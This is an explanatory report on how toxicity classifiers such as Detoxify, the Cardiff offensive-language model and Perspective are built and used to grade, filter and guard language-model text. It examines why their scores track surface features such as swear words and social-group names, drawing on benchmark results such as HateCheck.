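# Toxicity classifiers as evaluators: how Detoxify, the Cardiff offensive-language models and similar tools fail on surface features of text

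## What these classifiers are and how they are used to evaluate text

A toxicity classifier is a small language model that gives a piece of text one or more scores for rudeness, insult, threat or hate. These classifiers were first used to moderate comments, where a high score could get a post deleted or set aside for a human moderator. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since used them to grade what a model writes, filter the text it learns from, and steer it during training.

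In all of these uses, the score is used in place of a human judgement about what a text means. The classifiers were trained to predict that judgement from labelled comments and tweets, but a model can do well on such data with a much cruder rule, such as that any text containing a slur is hateful. Swear words, group names, quotation marks and spelling are surface features, meaning that they often accompany abuse but are not themselves abuse. The main worry about using these tools as evaluators is how far their scores depend on such features.

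Detoxify and the Cardiff offensive model, two of the classifiers discussed most below, are free to download, and their makers built them the same way. They started from a general language model that had already learned English by filling in hidden words in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then added a small output layer and continued the training on texts that people had labelled, which is called fine-tuning. The general models are BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, and RoBERTa, a 2019 version from Facebook with the same design and a longer, better tuned pretraining. Perspective, the third classifier, is a Google service that users reach over the internet.

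### Detoxify

Detoxify is an open-source Python library from Unitary, a content moderation company. Its documentation, *Detoxify* (Hanu and Thewlis), describes three main models, one for each of three public competitions that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran on the data science site Kaggle. According to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, Jigsaw set up the competitions after users complained in 2017 that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences naming a race, a sexual orientation or a disability.

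| Model | Base model | Competition and source of comments | Labels returned | Reported score | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | BERT | 2018, Wikipedia | 6 | 98.64 (mean AUC over the labels) | 98.86 |
| unbiased | RoBERTa | 2019, Civil Comments | 7 | 93.74 (combined bias metric) | 94.73 |
| multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa | 2020, both sources | 7 | 92.11 (AUC on toxicity) | 95.36 |

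Civil Comments was a commenting platform for news sites. XLM-RoBERTa is a version of RoBERTa pretrained on 100 languages. Detoxify's models score slightly below the winning entries, which is a good result because each is a single network and the winning entries combined several models.

Detoxify's original model returns scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. The other two models add sexually explicit content. Detoxify is a multi-label classifier that scores each label independently, so one comment can be obscene, insulting and threatening at once, and the scores need not add up to a fixed total. For toxicity, the main label, Jigsaw asked up to ten people per comment whether it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion, then aggregated their answers. This definition excludes a calm paragraph of dangerous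 instructions but may well cover a friendly reply full of swearing.

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an AUC of 98.64% does not mean that the model judges 98.64% of comments correctly. If a classifier gave every toxic comment 0.04 and every harmless one 0.03, its AUC would be perfect, but a user who flagged everything above 0.5 would catch no toxic comments. This cut-off is called the threshold, and none of the competition figures is tied to a particular one.

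The unbiased model's score of 93.74 combines an overall AUC with three AUCs for each identity group. Jigsaw designed this 2019 metric to penalise classifiers that treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. The first of the three uses only comments that mention the group. The second compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not, and it falls when the mere mention of, say, Muslims makes the classifier rank a harmless comment as more toxic. The third compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless ones that do not. Hanu and Thewlis also trained the model on nine identity labels, including female, black, Jewish and homosexual. The name "unbiased" refers to the aim of reducing this bias and does not mean that the bias has been eliminated.

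Two evaluations that both report a "Detoxify" score can also have used different weights. Unitary replaced the weights of the unbiased model in September 2021 with a version trained on the data of the first two competitions, and replaced the multilingual model a month later. The original and unbiased models also have lighter versions built on a smaller network, ALBERT, which score 98.28 and 93.36. The multilingual model covers seven languages, with AUCs ranging from 89.18% on Italian to 97.19% on Turkish. Copies of the models are also on Hugging Face, the site where most developers download models, but Hanu warns in the model card there, *Detoxify*, that they give different results from the library. Users downloaded the Hugging Face copy of the unbiased model 74,822 times in a single month in mid-2026.

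### The Cardiff offensive model

The Cardiff offensive model (cardiffnlp/twitter-roberta-base-offensive) is a classifier for tweets. Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *TweetEval*, built it as a baseline for a benchmark of seven tweet classification tasks. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining on English tweets from May 2018 to August 2019, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. The paper gives the number of pretraining tweets as 60 million, while the model card, Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Offensive Language Identification*, gives about 58 million. Hate speech is a separate task in the benchmark with its own classifier, and results for the hate speech classifier do not carry over to the offensive model.

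For offensive language, the benchmark uses the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which contains 14,100 tweets. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*. Because offensive tweets are rare in a random sample, they searched for phrases that tend to bring up abuse, half of them political ("MAGA", "antifa", "gun control", "liberals") and half not ("she is", "you are"), until roughly a third of the collection was offensive. Two crowd workers labelled each tweet, and a third decided where they disagreed. The first two disagreed about 40% of the time, counting disagreements over the type and target of an offence as well as its presence. "Offensive" covers insults, threats and any profanity. OLID also records whether an offence has a target and who the target is, but the Cardiff model learned only to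 distinguish offensive tweets from the rest.

The model returns two scores that add up to one. For "Good night" with a smiling emoji, Cardiff NLP show 0.9073 for not offensive and 0.0927 for offensive. It is not a multi-label classifier, so the scores don't show whether a flagged text was a threat, an insult or a stray swear word. In the training tweets, placeholders replace user names and links, and Cardiff NLP supply a few lines of code that turn every word beginning with @ into "@user" and every web address into "http". An evaluator who skips this step, or who gives the model long chatbot answers, is scoring text unlike the fine-tuning data.

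The usual measure for this model is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive texts that the classifier flags). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the offensive and harmless classes, giving both equal weight. About 72% of OLID's 860 test tweets are harmless, so a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of about 72% but a macro F1 of only 0.42.

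Barbieri and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.805 for the original Cardiff model, averaged over three training runs. A later version pretrained on more recent tweets, Cardiff NLP's *twitter-roberta-base-2021-124m-offensive*, has a reported macro F1 of 0.823 and an accuracy of 85.8%, or 122 errors on 860 tweets. This is close to the 0.829 reached by the best of 104 entries in the original OLID competition in 2019, according to *OffensEval 2023* (Zampieri, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023). A macro F1 this high can hide many missed offensive tweets. One of the baseline networks in the OLID paper scored 0.80 despite finding only 63% of the offensive tweets, because it did so well on the non-offensive majority. Cardiff NLP do not publish the same breakdown for their model.

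### Perspective

Perspective is a Google Jigsaw service that gives a text percentage scores for attributes such as toxicity, profanity and identity attack. Google will close it on 31 December 2026, but it has been researchers' standard tool for years, and most of the published evidence on how toxicity classifiers fail comes from it. Detoxify took its data and its definition of toxicity from competitions that Jigsaw set. The two are still different models, and Google could change Perspective at any time without its users choosing a new version. A fault found in Perspective is therefore only a reason to test Detoxify for the same fault. It is an even weaker guide to the Cardiff model, which was trained on different texts with a different label.

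### Three uses as an evaluator

These classifiers are most often used to score model outputs. An evaluator gives a language model a set of prompts, runs the classifier over the replies, and reports the average score or the share of replies above a threshold. Amazon's evaluation library FMEval averages the scores. By default, it uses Detoxify's unbiased model and draws 100 prompts from the chosen dataset, according to Amazon's *Toxicity*, in documentation current in May 2026. In Amazon's worked example, a language model continues a news story about an armed robbery. The continuation, in which the robber demands money and the victim fears for his life, scores 0.0013 for toxicity and less than 0.0001 for threat. These low scores are correct under Jigsaw's definition, since the text describes a threat rather than making one, but a reader who takes "toxicity" to mean violent content would misread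 them. Amazon cautions that the scores may be biased or unreliable and offers the detectors "for convenience only".

Developers can also use a classifier's scores in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, the developer assigns it a numerical reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. One minus the toxicity score is an obvious reward for a developer who wants a polite model. A cruder method is to score documents before training and discard those above a threshold. Errors do more harm in training than in grading. If a classifier wrongly flags sentences about gay people, a grader gets a toxicity figure that is somewhat too high, whereas a developer who trains on the scores may get a model that avoids the subject.

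Auditing a deployed system means applying the classifier to text from a product that already has users. An auditor can score a sample of logged conversations afterwards, or a guardrail can check texts continuously. A guardrail is software that sits between the model and the user and blocks or edits texts. Pre-release tests also inform decisions about deployment. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes organisations that increasingly rely on toxicity benchmarks to certify models for customer-facing use.

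Detoxify is still widely used in guardrails. Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language* (2024), a ready-made check still available in late 2026, runs Detoxify's original model on each sentence of a reply and removes the sentence if any label scores above 0.5. Databricks includes this check as a scorer in its evaluation tools. Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner*, part of the LLM Guard library, applies the Hugging Face copy of the unbiased model, the one with the warning on its card, to user prompts, also with a default threshold of 0.5. Protect AI offers the same scan for model responses. Part of the appeal is speed. Protect AI measured an average of about 5 milliseconds for a short input on a graphics processor with optimised code.

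Documentation is not always a reliable guide to what a tool runs, so an auditor has to check the installed code. The Guardrails AI page names the original model but lists sexually explicit content among the labels it checks, a label the original model lacks. A walkthrough of the same check, Guardrails AI's *Check whether an LLM-generated response contains toxic language*, names the unbiased model instead and gives the default threshold as 0.25. A sentence that scores 0.3 passes under the page's description but is removed under the walkthrough's.

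Some newer tools use a large language model to judge toxicity instead of a dedicated classifier. DeepEval, another popular evaluation suite, does this in its *Toxicity* metric, and Guardrails AI (2026) added a check of this kind in March 2026 as an alternative to the one built on Detoxify. None of these products documents the Cardiff offensive model as its detector. Today that model matters for evaluation mostly because it appears in research code and in studies that already used it.

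### HateCheck

Ordinary test scores cannot show whether a classifier reacts to words or to meaning. The test comments usually come from the same source as the training comments, so a crude rule that works on one set works on the other. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote 3,728 short English test cases in 29 groups, each group testing one ability of a hate speech classifier. They listed 59 candidate abilities based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They kept those for which they could write texts with a clear right answer, and left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

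Eighteen of the groups contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and insults with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from the hateful "I hate immigrants". Two texts with nearly identical wording but opposite correct labels form a contrast test, and a classifier that reacts mainly to the word "immigrants" will get one of them wrong. Most of the texts come from templates with a slot for a group of people, which Röttger and colleagues filled with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

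To check the labels, five annotators from a trained pool of ten judged every text. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the 3,901 original texts. Röttger and colleagues dropped the 22 disputed texts and all others from the same templates, 173 texts in total. The remaining texts therefore have almost none of the disagreement over labels that complicates most datasets in this field.

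HateCheck's labels record hate speech rather than toxicity, and it defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. "You make me sick", said to an individual, is therefore labelled non-hateful, though most people would call it toxic in Jigsaw's sense. For this reason, Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's "identity attack" score instead of its toxicity score, and counted a text as hateful if it scored 50% or more. They tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja, Two Hat's commercial moderation service, in January 2021. The other two systems were BERT models that they fine-tuned on collections of tweets, one published by Davidson and colleagues in 2017 and the other by Founta and colleagues in 2018. Both collections are separate from Jigsaw's comments and from OLID.

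| System | Accuracy on 2,563 hateful cases | Accuracy on 1,165 non-hateful cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson tweets | 75.5% | 36.0% | 63.2% |
| BERT, Founta tweets | 65.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 89.5% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 86.6% | 33.2% |

The overall column gives inflated scores to systems that flag a lot, because more than two thirds of the cases are hateful. A program that called every text hateful would score 68.8%, better than both BERT models. The separate columns for hateful and harmless cases are more useful. Perspective missed 10.5% of the hateful cases (its false negative rate on this suite) and flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). These figures don't estimate its error rates on everyday text, because Röttger and colleagues chose harmless cases that look like hate, and such sentences are rare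 in ordinary comments. Passing a group of tests shows only that one particular weakness did not turn up.

Röttger and colleagues did not test Detoxify or the Cardiff offensive model, but they published all their test cases, so anyone who relies on either classifier can run the suite on the version and threshold they use. With Detoxify, they would need to use the identity attack score or relabel the cases that are abusive but do not target a protected group.

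## Why swear words decide so much of the score

Classifiers such as Detoxify and the Cardiff offensive model learn, without any list of forbidden words, to give higher scores to text that contains swearing, because swearing and the "toxic" or "offensive" label usually went together in their training texts. Much of that overlap comes from the way researchers collect and label those texts.

### How swearing comes to predict the label

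Offensive posts make up less than 3% of social media, according to *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022), so a random sample would contain very few. Researchers therefore look for text that is more likely to be offensive, and some search directly for slurs and swear words. Yin and Zubiaga compared three collections of tweets: Davidson and Founta, which were used to train the BERT models in the HateCheck study, and OLID, which was used to train the Cardiff model. They searched each collection for words from a list of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, and "offensive" includes tweets labelled abusive or hateful.

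| Collection | How the researchers found tweets | Tweets with a listed word | Offensive, among tweets with a listed word | Offensive, among tweets without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Search for slurs, plus other tweets by the same users | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| Founta | Random sample, topped up using slurs, swear words and negative sentiment | 32% | 83% | 8% |
| OLID | Search for phrases such as "you are" and "MAGA" | 15% | 72% | 26% |

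In the Founta collection, a tweet with a listed word is about ten times as likely to have an offensive label as a tweet without one. The link is weaker but still strong in OLID, whose creators did not search for swear words. *Investigating the role of swear words in abusive language detection tasks* (Pamungkas, Basile and Patti, 2022) used a shorter list of 349 words and found swearing in 1,111 of the 4,400 offensive tweets in OLID's training set (25%) and 209 of the 8,840 harmless ones (2%). A swear word is good evidence for the label, since 84% of the tweets that contain one are labelled offensive. But three quarters of the offensive tweets contain no listed word, so a classifier has to find those some other way. None of these counts covers the Jigsaw comments used to train Detoxify.

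Annotators strengthen the link between swear words and toxicity scores. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that crowd workers rely on individual words more than experts do, and that clear instructions reduce this reliance. Davidson explicitly told annotators not to judge a tweet by its words in isolation. Founta's annotators started from very brief definitions, and their labels follow the listed words more closely.

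Annotators also usually see a tweet without the conversation around it. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), annotators labelled the same tweets again with the earlier messages in view, and the number labelled abusive fell from 1,472 to 800, or from 18% of the collection to 10%. The tweets that changed label often contained profanity, as friends swear at each other without meaning offence. A classifier trained on the original labels would have learned to label such tweets abusive.

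### From a word to a score

Before a text reaches the network, a program called a tokenizer splits it into units from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 30,000 entries for BERT and 50,000 for RoBERTa. Common words are usually a single unit, while rare words break into several pieces, known as subword tokens. The best-known swear words are common enough to stay whole in most cases, although a misspelling can break them up. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and that list is the same wherever the token occurs. The network's layers then adjust the numbers according to the surrounding words, and the output layer reduces the result to a single raw number for each label, the logit. In a multi-label classifier such as Detoxify, a standard formula turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

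score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Large positive logits give scores close to 1, and large negative ones close to 0. The Cardiff model has a logit for each of its two classes, and its "offensive" score comes from putting the difference between them into the same formula.

One swear word can outweigh the friendly words around it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier starts every comment at a logit of −4, adds 5 for a swear word and subtracts 0.5 for friendly words. "Thanks, that was f\*cking brilliant" then has a logit of −4 + 5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. Without the swear word, the logit is −4.5 and the score is 0.01. The friendly words would have to subtract more than 1 to bring the original comment below a threshold of 0.5.

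A real network's layers can make the effect of a swear word depend on the words around it, instead of adding a fixed amount, so that "thanks" and "brilliant" cancel most of the 5. Whether the network learns to do this depends on its training. During fine-tuning, a program compares the model's score for each text with the label and changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the error, over many thousands of texts. In OLID, a higher logit for swear words reduces the error on 1,111 tweets and increases it on 209.

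The simplest possible classifier would use one feature, whether a tweet contains a listed swear word. Fitted to OLID's counts, it would start from a logit of −0.96 and add 2.64 for swearing. It would then score tweets without a swear word at 0.28 and tweets with one at 0.84, which are the actual shares of offensive tweets in the two groups. To do better on the 209 harmless tweets that contain swear words, a classifier would have to detect whether the writer is attacking someone, which people can express in many different ways. Swearing is much more repetitive. Pamungkas and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which seven words made up about 90% of the swearing in a sample of tweets. The same few tokens therefore recur in the data, nearly always with the same label. Yin and Zubiaga point out that a model has also already learned from pretraining that these words are offensive.

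Pamungkas and colleagues also tested how hard it is for a model to learn to judge the way a swear word is used. They labeled 2,577 uses of swear words in tweets, marking each as abusive if the writer meant to insult or abuse a person or group. They then trained a BERT model to classify every word in a tweet as an abusive swear word, a non-abusive one or an ordinary word. The model identified ordinary words almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.995. Even with labels made for the purpose, it scored only 0.75 on non-abusive swear words and 0.42 on abusive ones. Some of the difficulty is in the task itself, since the two human annotators disagreed on about one in seven of the 1,511 uses in the first round.

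Training on more harmless examples that contain the listed words seems to help. Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT separately on each of their three collections. The Davidson collection contains 3,992 harmless tweets with a listed word, and the model trained on it recognised harmless tweets about equally well whether or not they contained one. The models trained on Founta and OLID wrongly flagged harmless uses much more often. The collections also differ in size and in what their labels mean, so the comparison is not controlled, but the result fits the idea that the classifier learns exceptions only when it sees enough of them.

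### What Detoxify does with friendly swearing

Unitary, which makes Detoxify, warns that a comment containing words associated with swearing, insults or hate speech is likely to be classified as toxic "even in the unbiased model", whatever the author's tone or intent, including when the author is joking or being self-deprecating. In early 2021, Unitary's Laura Hanu, James Thewlis and Sasha Haco wrote in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that insults or profanity will "almost always" produce a high score. Hanu gives a similar warning in her model card for Detoxify and adds that the effect could disadvantage minority groups that are already vulnerable.

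The same example appears on Unitary's page and in the *Scientific American* article. "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70% for toxicity, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". Adding that word raises the logit from about −7.6 to 5.8, a change of more than 13, compared with 5 in the invented example. The sentence insults an essay, not a person. However, "stupid" is an insult, not a swear word, so the example illustrates reliance on single words but does not measure the effect of profanity. Unitary does not name the model that produced the scores, and if it was the unbiased one, its weights have changed since.

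Another of Unitary's examples shows that Detoxify does more than detect offensive words. "Women are not as smart as men" contains no swear word or insult, yet it scores 91.41%.

These are single sentences, so they don't show how often Detoxify flags friendly, emphatic or self-deprecating swearing. We know of no published rate for Detoxify or the Cardiff offensive model, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023), which tested the version of Perspective that Jigsaw introduced in 2022. The benchmark included 18 harmless sentences with swear words, in the style of "Oh sh\*\*! Congratulations." Perspective gave all 18 a toxicity score above 0.5. GPT-3, a general language model prompted with a few examples, classified 83% of them as toxic.

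The 100% failure rate on 18 sentences can't be generalized to ordinary conversation, because Piedras and colleagues wrote the benchmark to expose Perspective's weaknesses and checked 15 of the 25 sentences in each category against Perspective as they wrote them. They also supplied the human toxicity ratings themselves. Still, those 18 sentences were about half of the 34 that Perspective flagged in the 250-sentence benchmark. Eight of the benchmark's ten categories consist of sentences meant to be toxic, such as politely worded blackmail and sexual harassment, and Perspective missed nearly all of them.

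The same paper cites a 2018 contrast test by Gröndahl and colleagues. An older version of Perspective scored "You are great" at 0.03, and inserting the f-word before "great" raised the score to 0.82. The logit rose by about 5, as in the invented example.

Self-deprecation is also difficult to classify because the harsh word does have a target. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) evaluated five detectors on messages between software developers. Developers use some of the same words to criticize their own work and to attack other people's, so a reliable classifier has to identify each word's target. Deleting the words before scoring would avoid some false alarms, but the classifier would then miss the genuine attacks.

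### When the label counts swearing as offensive

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the label the classifier was trained to predict. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's toxicity label, which is meant for comments likely to make someone leave a discussion. "Thanks, that was f\*cking brilliant" would make few people leave, so a high toxicity score is an error by that definition. Detoxify could register the swear word under its separate obscenity label and still give a low toxicity score.

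For OLID, by contrast, Zampieri and colleagues define an offensive post as one containing "any form of non-acceptable language (profanity) or a targeted offense", and they explicitly include swear words. A post counts as not offensive only if it contains neither offence nor profanity. Swearing at nobody in particular has its own subcategory, "untargeted", within the offensive class. One of their examples is a tweet celebrating the end of the "WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY F\*CKING LIFE". They kept the rule when they restated the scheme in 2023, describing the non-offensive class as "neither offensive nor profane".

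The Cardiff model learned from OLID's labels, and by those labels it is correct to flag a cheerful tweet that contains a swear word. The flag is an error only if an evaluator treats it as a measure of harm or hostility. A more accurate model would not solve this problem, because a model that reproduces OLID's labels better will flag harmless swearing more reliably. Each of these flags counts as correct in the Cardiff model's macro F1 of 0.805.

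In OLID, 524 of the 4,400 offensive training tweets (12%) are labelled untargeted. Annotations by Pamungkas and colleagues suggest that harmless swearing is more common than that. They judged 728 of the 1,296 swear words in the offensive training tweets (56%) not abusive. Most of these added emphasis or let off steam, as in "I was definitely drunk as sh\*t". This does not mean that more than half of the offensive tweets with swearing are harmless, because the 56% is a share of swear words, not tweets, and a tweet can contain a harmless swear word and still insult someone in other terms.

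The non-abusive share may be even higher outside OLID. Pamungkas and colleagues applied the same guidelines to 1,000 examples from another collection, built by searching tweets for vulgar words, and judged 796 of them not abusive.

OLID's annotators did not follow the profanity rule consistently either. Under the guidelines, nearly all of the 209 tweets that contain a swear word and are labelled harmless should have been labelled offensive. One of them thanks another user for brightening "my sh\*tty day". If the Cardiff model flagged a tweet like this in testing, the flag would be correct under the guidelines but would be scored as an error because of the label, and it would not be evidence of abuse in either case.

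Other datasets avoid the problem by giving profanity its own category. Zampieri and colleagues describe a 2021 competition on Spanish comments in which one label was "Non-offensive, but with expletive language". The Cardiff model has only two classes, so it cannot make this distinction.

### Why HateCheck gives a different result

HateCheck appears to contradict this. One of its 29 sets of sentences contains 100 harmless sentences with profanity, such as "Sh\*t, I forgot my keys". Röttger and colleagues report that Perspective classified 98 of them correctly in December 2020. A companion set contains 140 sentences that use profanity to express hate, such as one telling a whole group of people to "shut the f\*ck up once and for all".

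| System | Hate expressed with profanity (140 cases) | Harmless profanity (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity attack | 100% | 98% |
| BERT, Davidson tweets | 82.9% | 99% |
| BERT, Founta tweets | 72.9% | 100% |
| SiftNinja | 1.4% | 100% |

SiftNinja's perfect result on harmless profanity means little, since it flagged almost none of the hateful sentences either. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the other three systems can distinguish between different uses of some profane words.

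The difference comes mainly from the choice of attribute. Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's identity attack score, which is meant to detect hateful comments about someone's identity, whereas Piedras and colleagues used its toxicity score. A swear word can make a comment rude without attacking anyone's identity, so it is a much weaker predictor of identity attack than of toxicity, and a classifier for identity attack gains less by relying on it.

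In the Davidson tweets, how well a listed word predicts a positive label depends on which tweets count as positive. If hateful and offensive tweets both count, 84% of the tweets with a listed word are positive, as in the table of collections above. Röttger and colleagues counted only the hateful tweets as positive and grouped the merely offensive ones with the harmless ones. By that measure, Yin and Zubiaga's counts give 1,408 positive tweets among the 24,563 with a listed word, or 6%, so the shortcut no longer works. A BERT model trained on these labels, which mark many thousands of tweets with swear words or slurs as "not hateful", classified 99% of HateCheck's harmless profanity correctly.

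The two Perspective results can't be compared directly, because Jigsaw updated the model between the tests and the sentences were different. Some of the success on HateCheck may also come from group names. The hateful sentences with profanity name a group of people, while the harmless examples that Röttger and colleagues print do not. A classifier could therefore get both sets right by detecting the group name, a shortcut that causes errors of its own, without distinguishing how the swear word is used.

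Detoxify returns toxicity, obscenity and identity attack scores for every text, so its users can check how the choice of label affects the result. Running HateCheck's 100 harmless sentences through it would show how many score above 0.5 on each label. An evaluator who wants to measure hate could then use the identity attack score and leave swearing out of the result. The Guardrails AI check, which is built on Detoxify, acts on any label, so a high obscenity score is enough for it to delete a friendly sentence even when the toxicity score is low.

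## Harmless text that scores as toxic

A text can cross the toxicity threshold without containing any abuse or swearing. Unitary cites two examples from the 2017 complaints about Perspective, which scored "I am a gay black woman" 87% for toxicity and "I am a woman who is deaf" 77%. Classifiers learn to associate group names with toxicity for the same reason they do swear words, because both appear more often in comments that annotators labelled toxic.

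### Names of social groups

Research on this fault began inside Jigsaw. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then nearly six in ten comments with the word "gay" were toxic. The last column of the table gives this estimate for seven terms, which is rough because the published percentages are rounded.

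| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Toxic, among comments with the term (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

As with swear words, a network trained on so few harmless examples of a word such as "gay" makes few extra errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Toxic comments also tend to be short, which further raises the score of a short sentence such as "I am a gay man".

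Dixon and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. For each term over-represented in toxic comments, they added enough passages to bring its toxic share down to the average for comments of similar length. For comparison, they trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They tested both on 77,000 sentences built from templates, half toxic and half harmless, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything". For each term, they measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, and added up the differences. The total fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose by 5% with the random ones, so the improvement came from balancing the data rather than adding more of it. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after). Some terms still had higher false positive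 rates than others.

The same bias can hurt different people depending on how a site uses the score. If a website deletes every comment above a threshold, people who write about being gay lose their comments. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators read the highest-scoring comments first and then publish them, those people's comments may appear sooner than everyone else's. In an evaluation of language models, the bias raises the toxicity score of whichever model's output mentions the affected groups more often.

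### Jigsaw's second competition and the "unbiased" model

For its 2019 competition, Jigsaw supplied labels for the groups that a comment mentions as well as for its toxicity. Human labelers catch references that a word list misses, such as "same-sex marriage". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of 1.8 million online comments, 450,000 of which have group labels. About 8% of all the comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those mentioning gay people and 21% of those mentioning transgender people. Without correction, training on such data would likewise favor classifiers that rely on group names.

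When Unitary trained Detoxify's unbiased model, it made toxicity mistakes count more on comments that also had group labels. It also trained the model to predict which groups a comment mentions, as outputs separate from toxicity, so that the model would learn to tell the two apart. Detoxify's original model has neither correction, so Guardrails AI's check, whose documentation names the original model, would not benefit from either.

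Papers and model cards often refer to the competition's three bias AUCs by their technical names. Subgroup AUC covers only comments that mention the group. BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic ones that do not, and a low value suggests false positives. BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless ones that do not, and a low value suggests missed abuse.

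A gain on BPSN AUC means that fewer harmless comments about the group outrank toxic comments about other things, but harmless comments about the group can still score above the threshold. Suppose a classifier gives every toxic comment 0.9, every harmless comment about Muslims 0.6 and every other harmless comment 0.05. All three AUCs are perfect, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags every harmless comment about Muslims.

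Borkan and colleagues therefore added a measure called the average equality gap, which can compare harmless comments with other harmless comments. They applied it, using the same kind of template sentences, to the first version of Perspective's toxicity model and to version 6, which Jigsaw had trained with the method from Dixon's study. The last two columns below restate the gap as a probability, where 50% means no shift.

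| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Chance that a harmless sentence with the term outscores a harmless one with another term, version 1 | Same, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76% | 82% |

In version 1, a toxic sentence about another group scored higher than a harmless one containing "homosexual" only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Version 6 fixed most of this, but harmless sentences containing "gay" still scored higher than almost all other harmless sentences, so a user who set a low threshold could flag many of them.

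The improvement was also more limited on real comments. Version 6 did better than version 1 on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the harmless text, but the two versions differed much less when Borkan and colleagues included longer comments. Even on the short comments, results did not improve for black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text.

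According to Hanu's model card, Unitary limited the extra training labels and the bias score for Detoxify's unbiased model to the nine groups with more than 500 examples in the competition's test set: men, women, gay people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, black people, white people and people with a mental illness. Transgender people, Asian people and people with physical disabilities are not included, so the score of 93.74 would not reveal a fault in sentences about these groups, including the one about the deaf woman. Unitary reports less biased predictions on harmless sentences that mention groups, but neither its article nor the model card gives a false positive rate for any group.

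### Tests of group names at a fixed threshold

HateCheck measures false positives at a fixed threshold. It has 126 neutral statements about groups, such as "I live with two [group]", and 189 positive ones, such as "[group] are great". Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective's identity attack score in December 2020 with a threshold of 50%. It classified 84.1% of the neutral statements correctly but only 54.0% of the positive ones, which means it flagged 87 positive statements as hate.

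Perspective could have passed HateCheck's profanity tests just by detecting group names. But it passed some of the neutral statements, so it does not flag every sentence that names a group. The positive statements may be harder because, like much hate speech, they make a sweeping claim or express a strong feeling about a whole group.

The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets correctly classified only 20.6% of the neutral statements and 21.7% of the positive ones. For the model trained on the Founta tweets, the figures were 58.7% and 52.9%. The two models have the same design, so the gap must come mostly from their training data. SiftNinja scored 100% on both sets, but it hardly flagged anything.

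Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) found similar errors with *Multilingual HateCheck*, which extends the suite to other languages. They tested a general Twitter model from Cardiff, not the Cardiff offensive model, after fine-tuning it on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Its accuracy on neutral statements ranged from 44.3% in Arabic to 88.6% in Polish, and on positive statements from 40.0% in Hindi to 81.4% in Italian. The Polish figure is high partly because the model flagged less Polish text overall, as it also missed more of the hateful statements in Polish.

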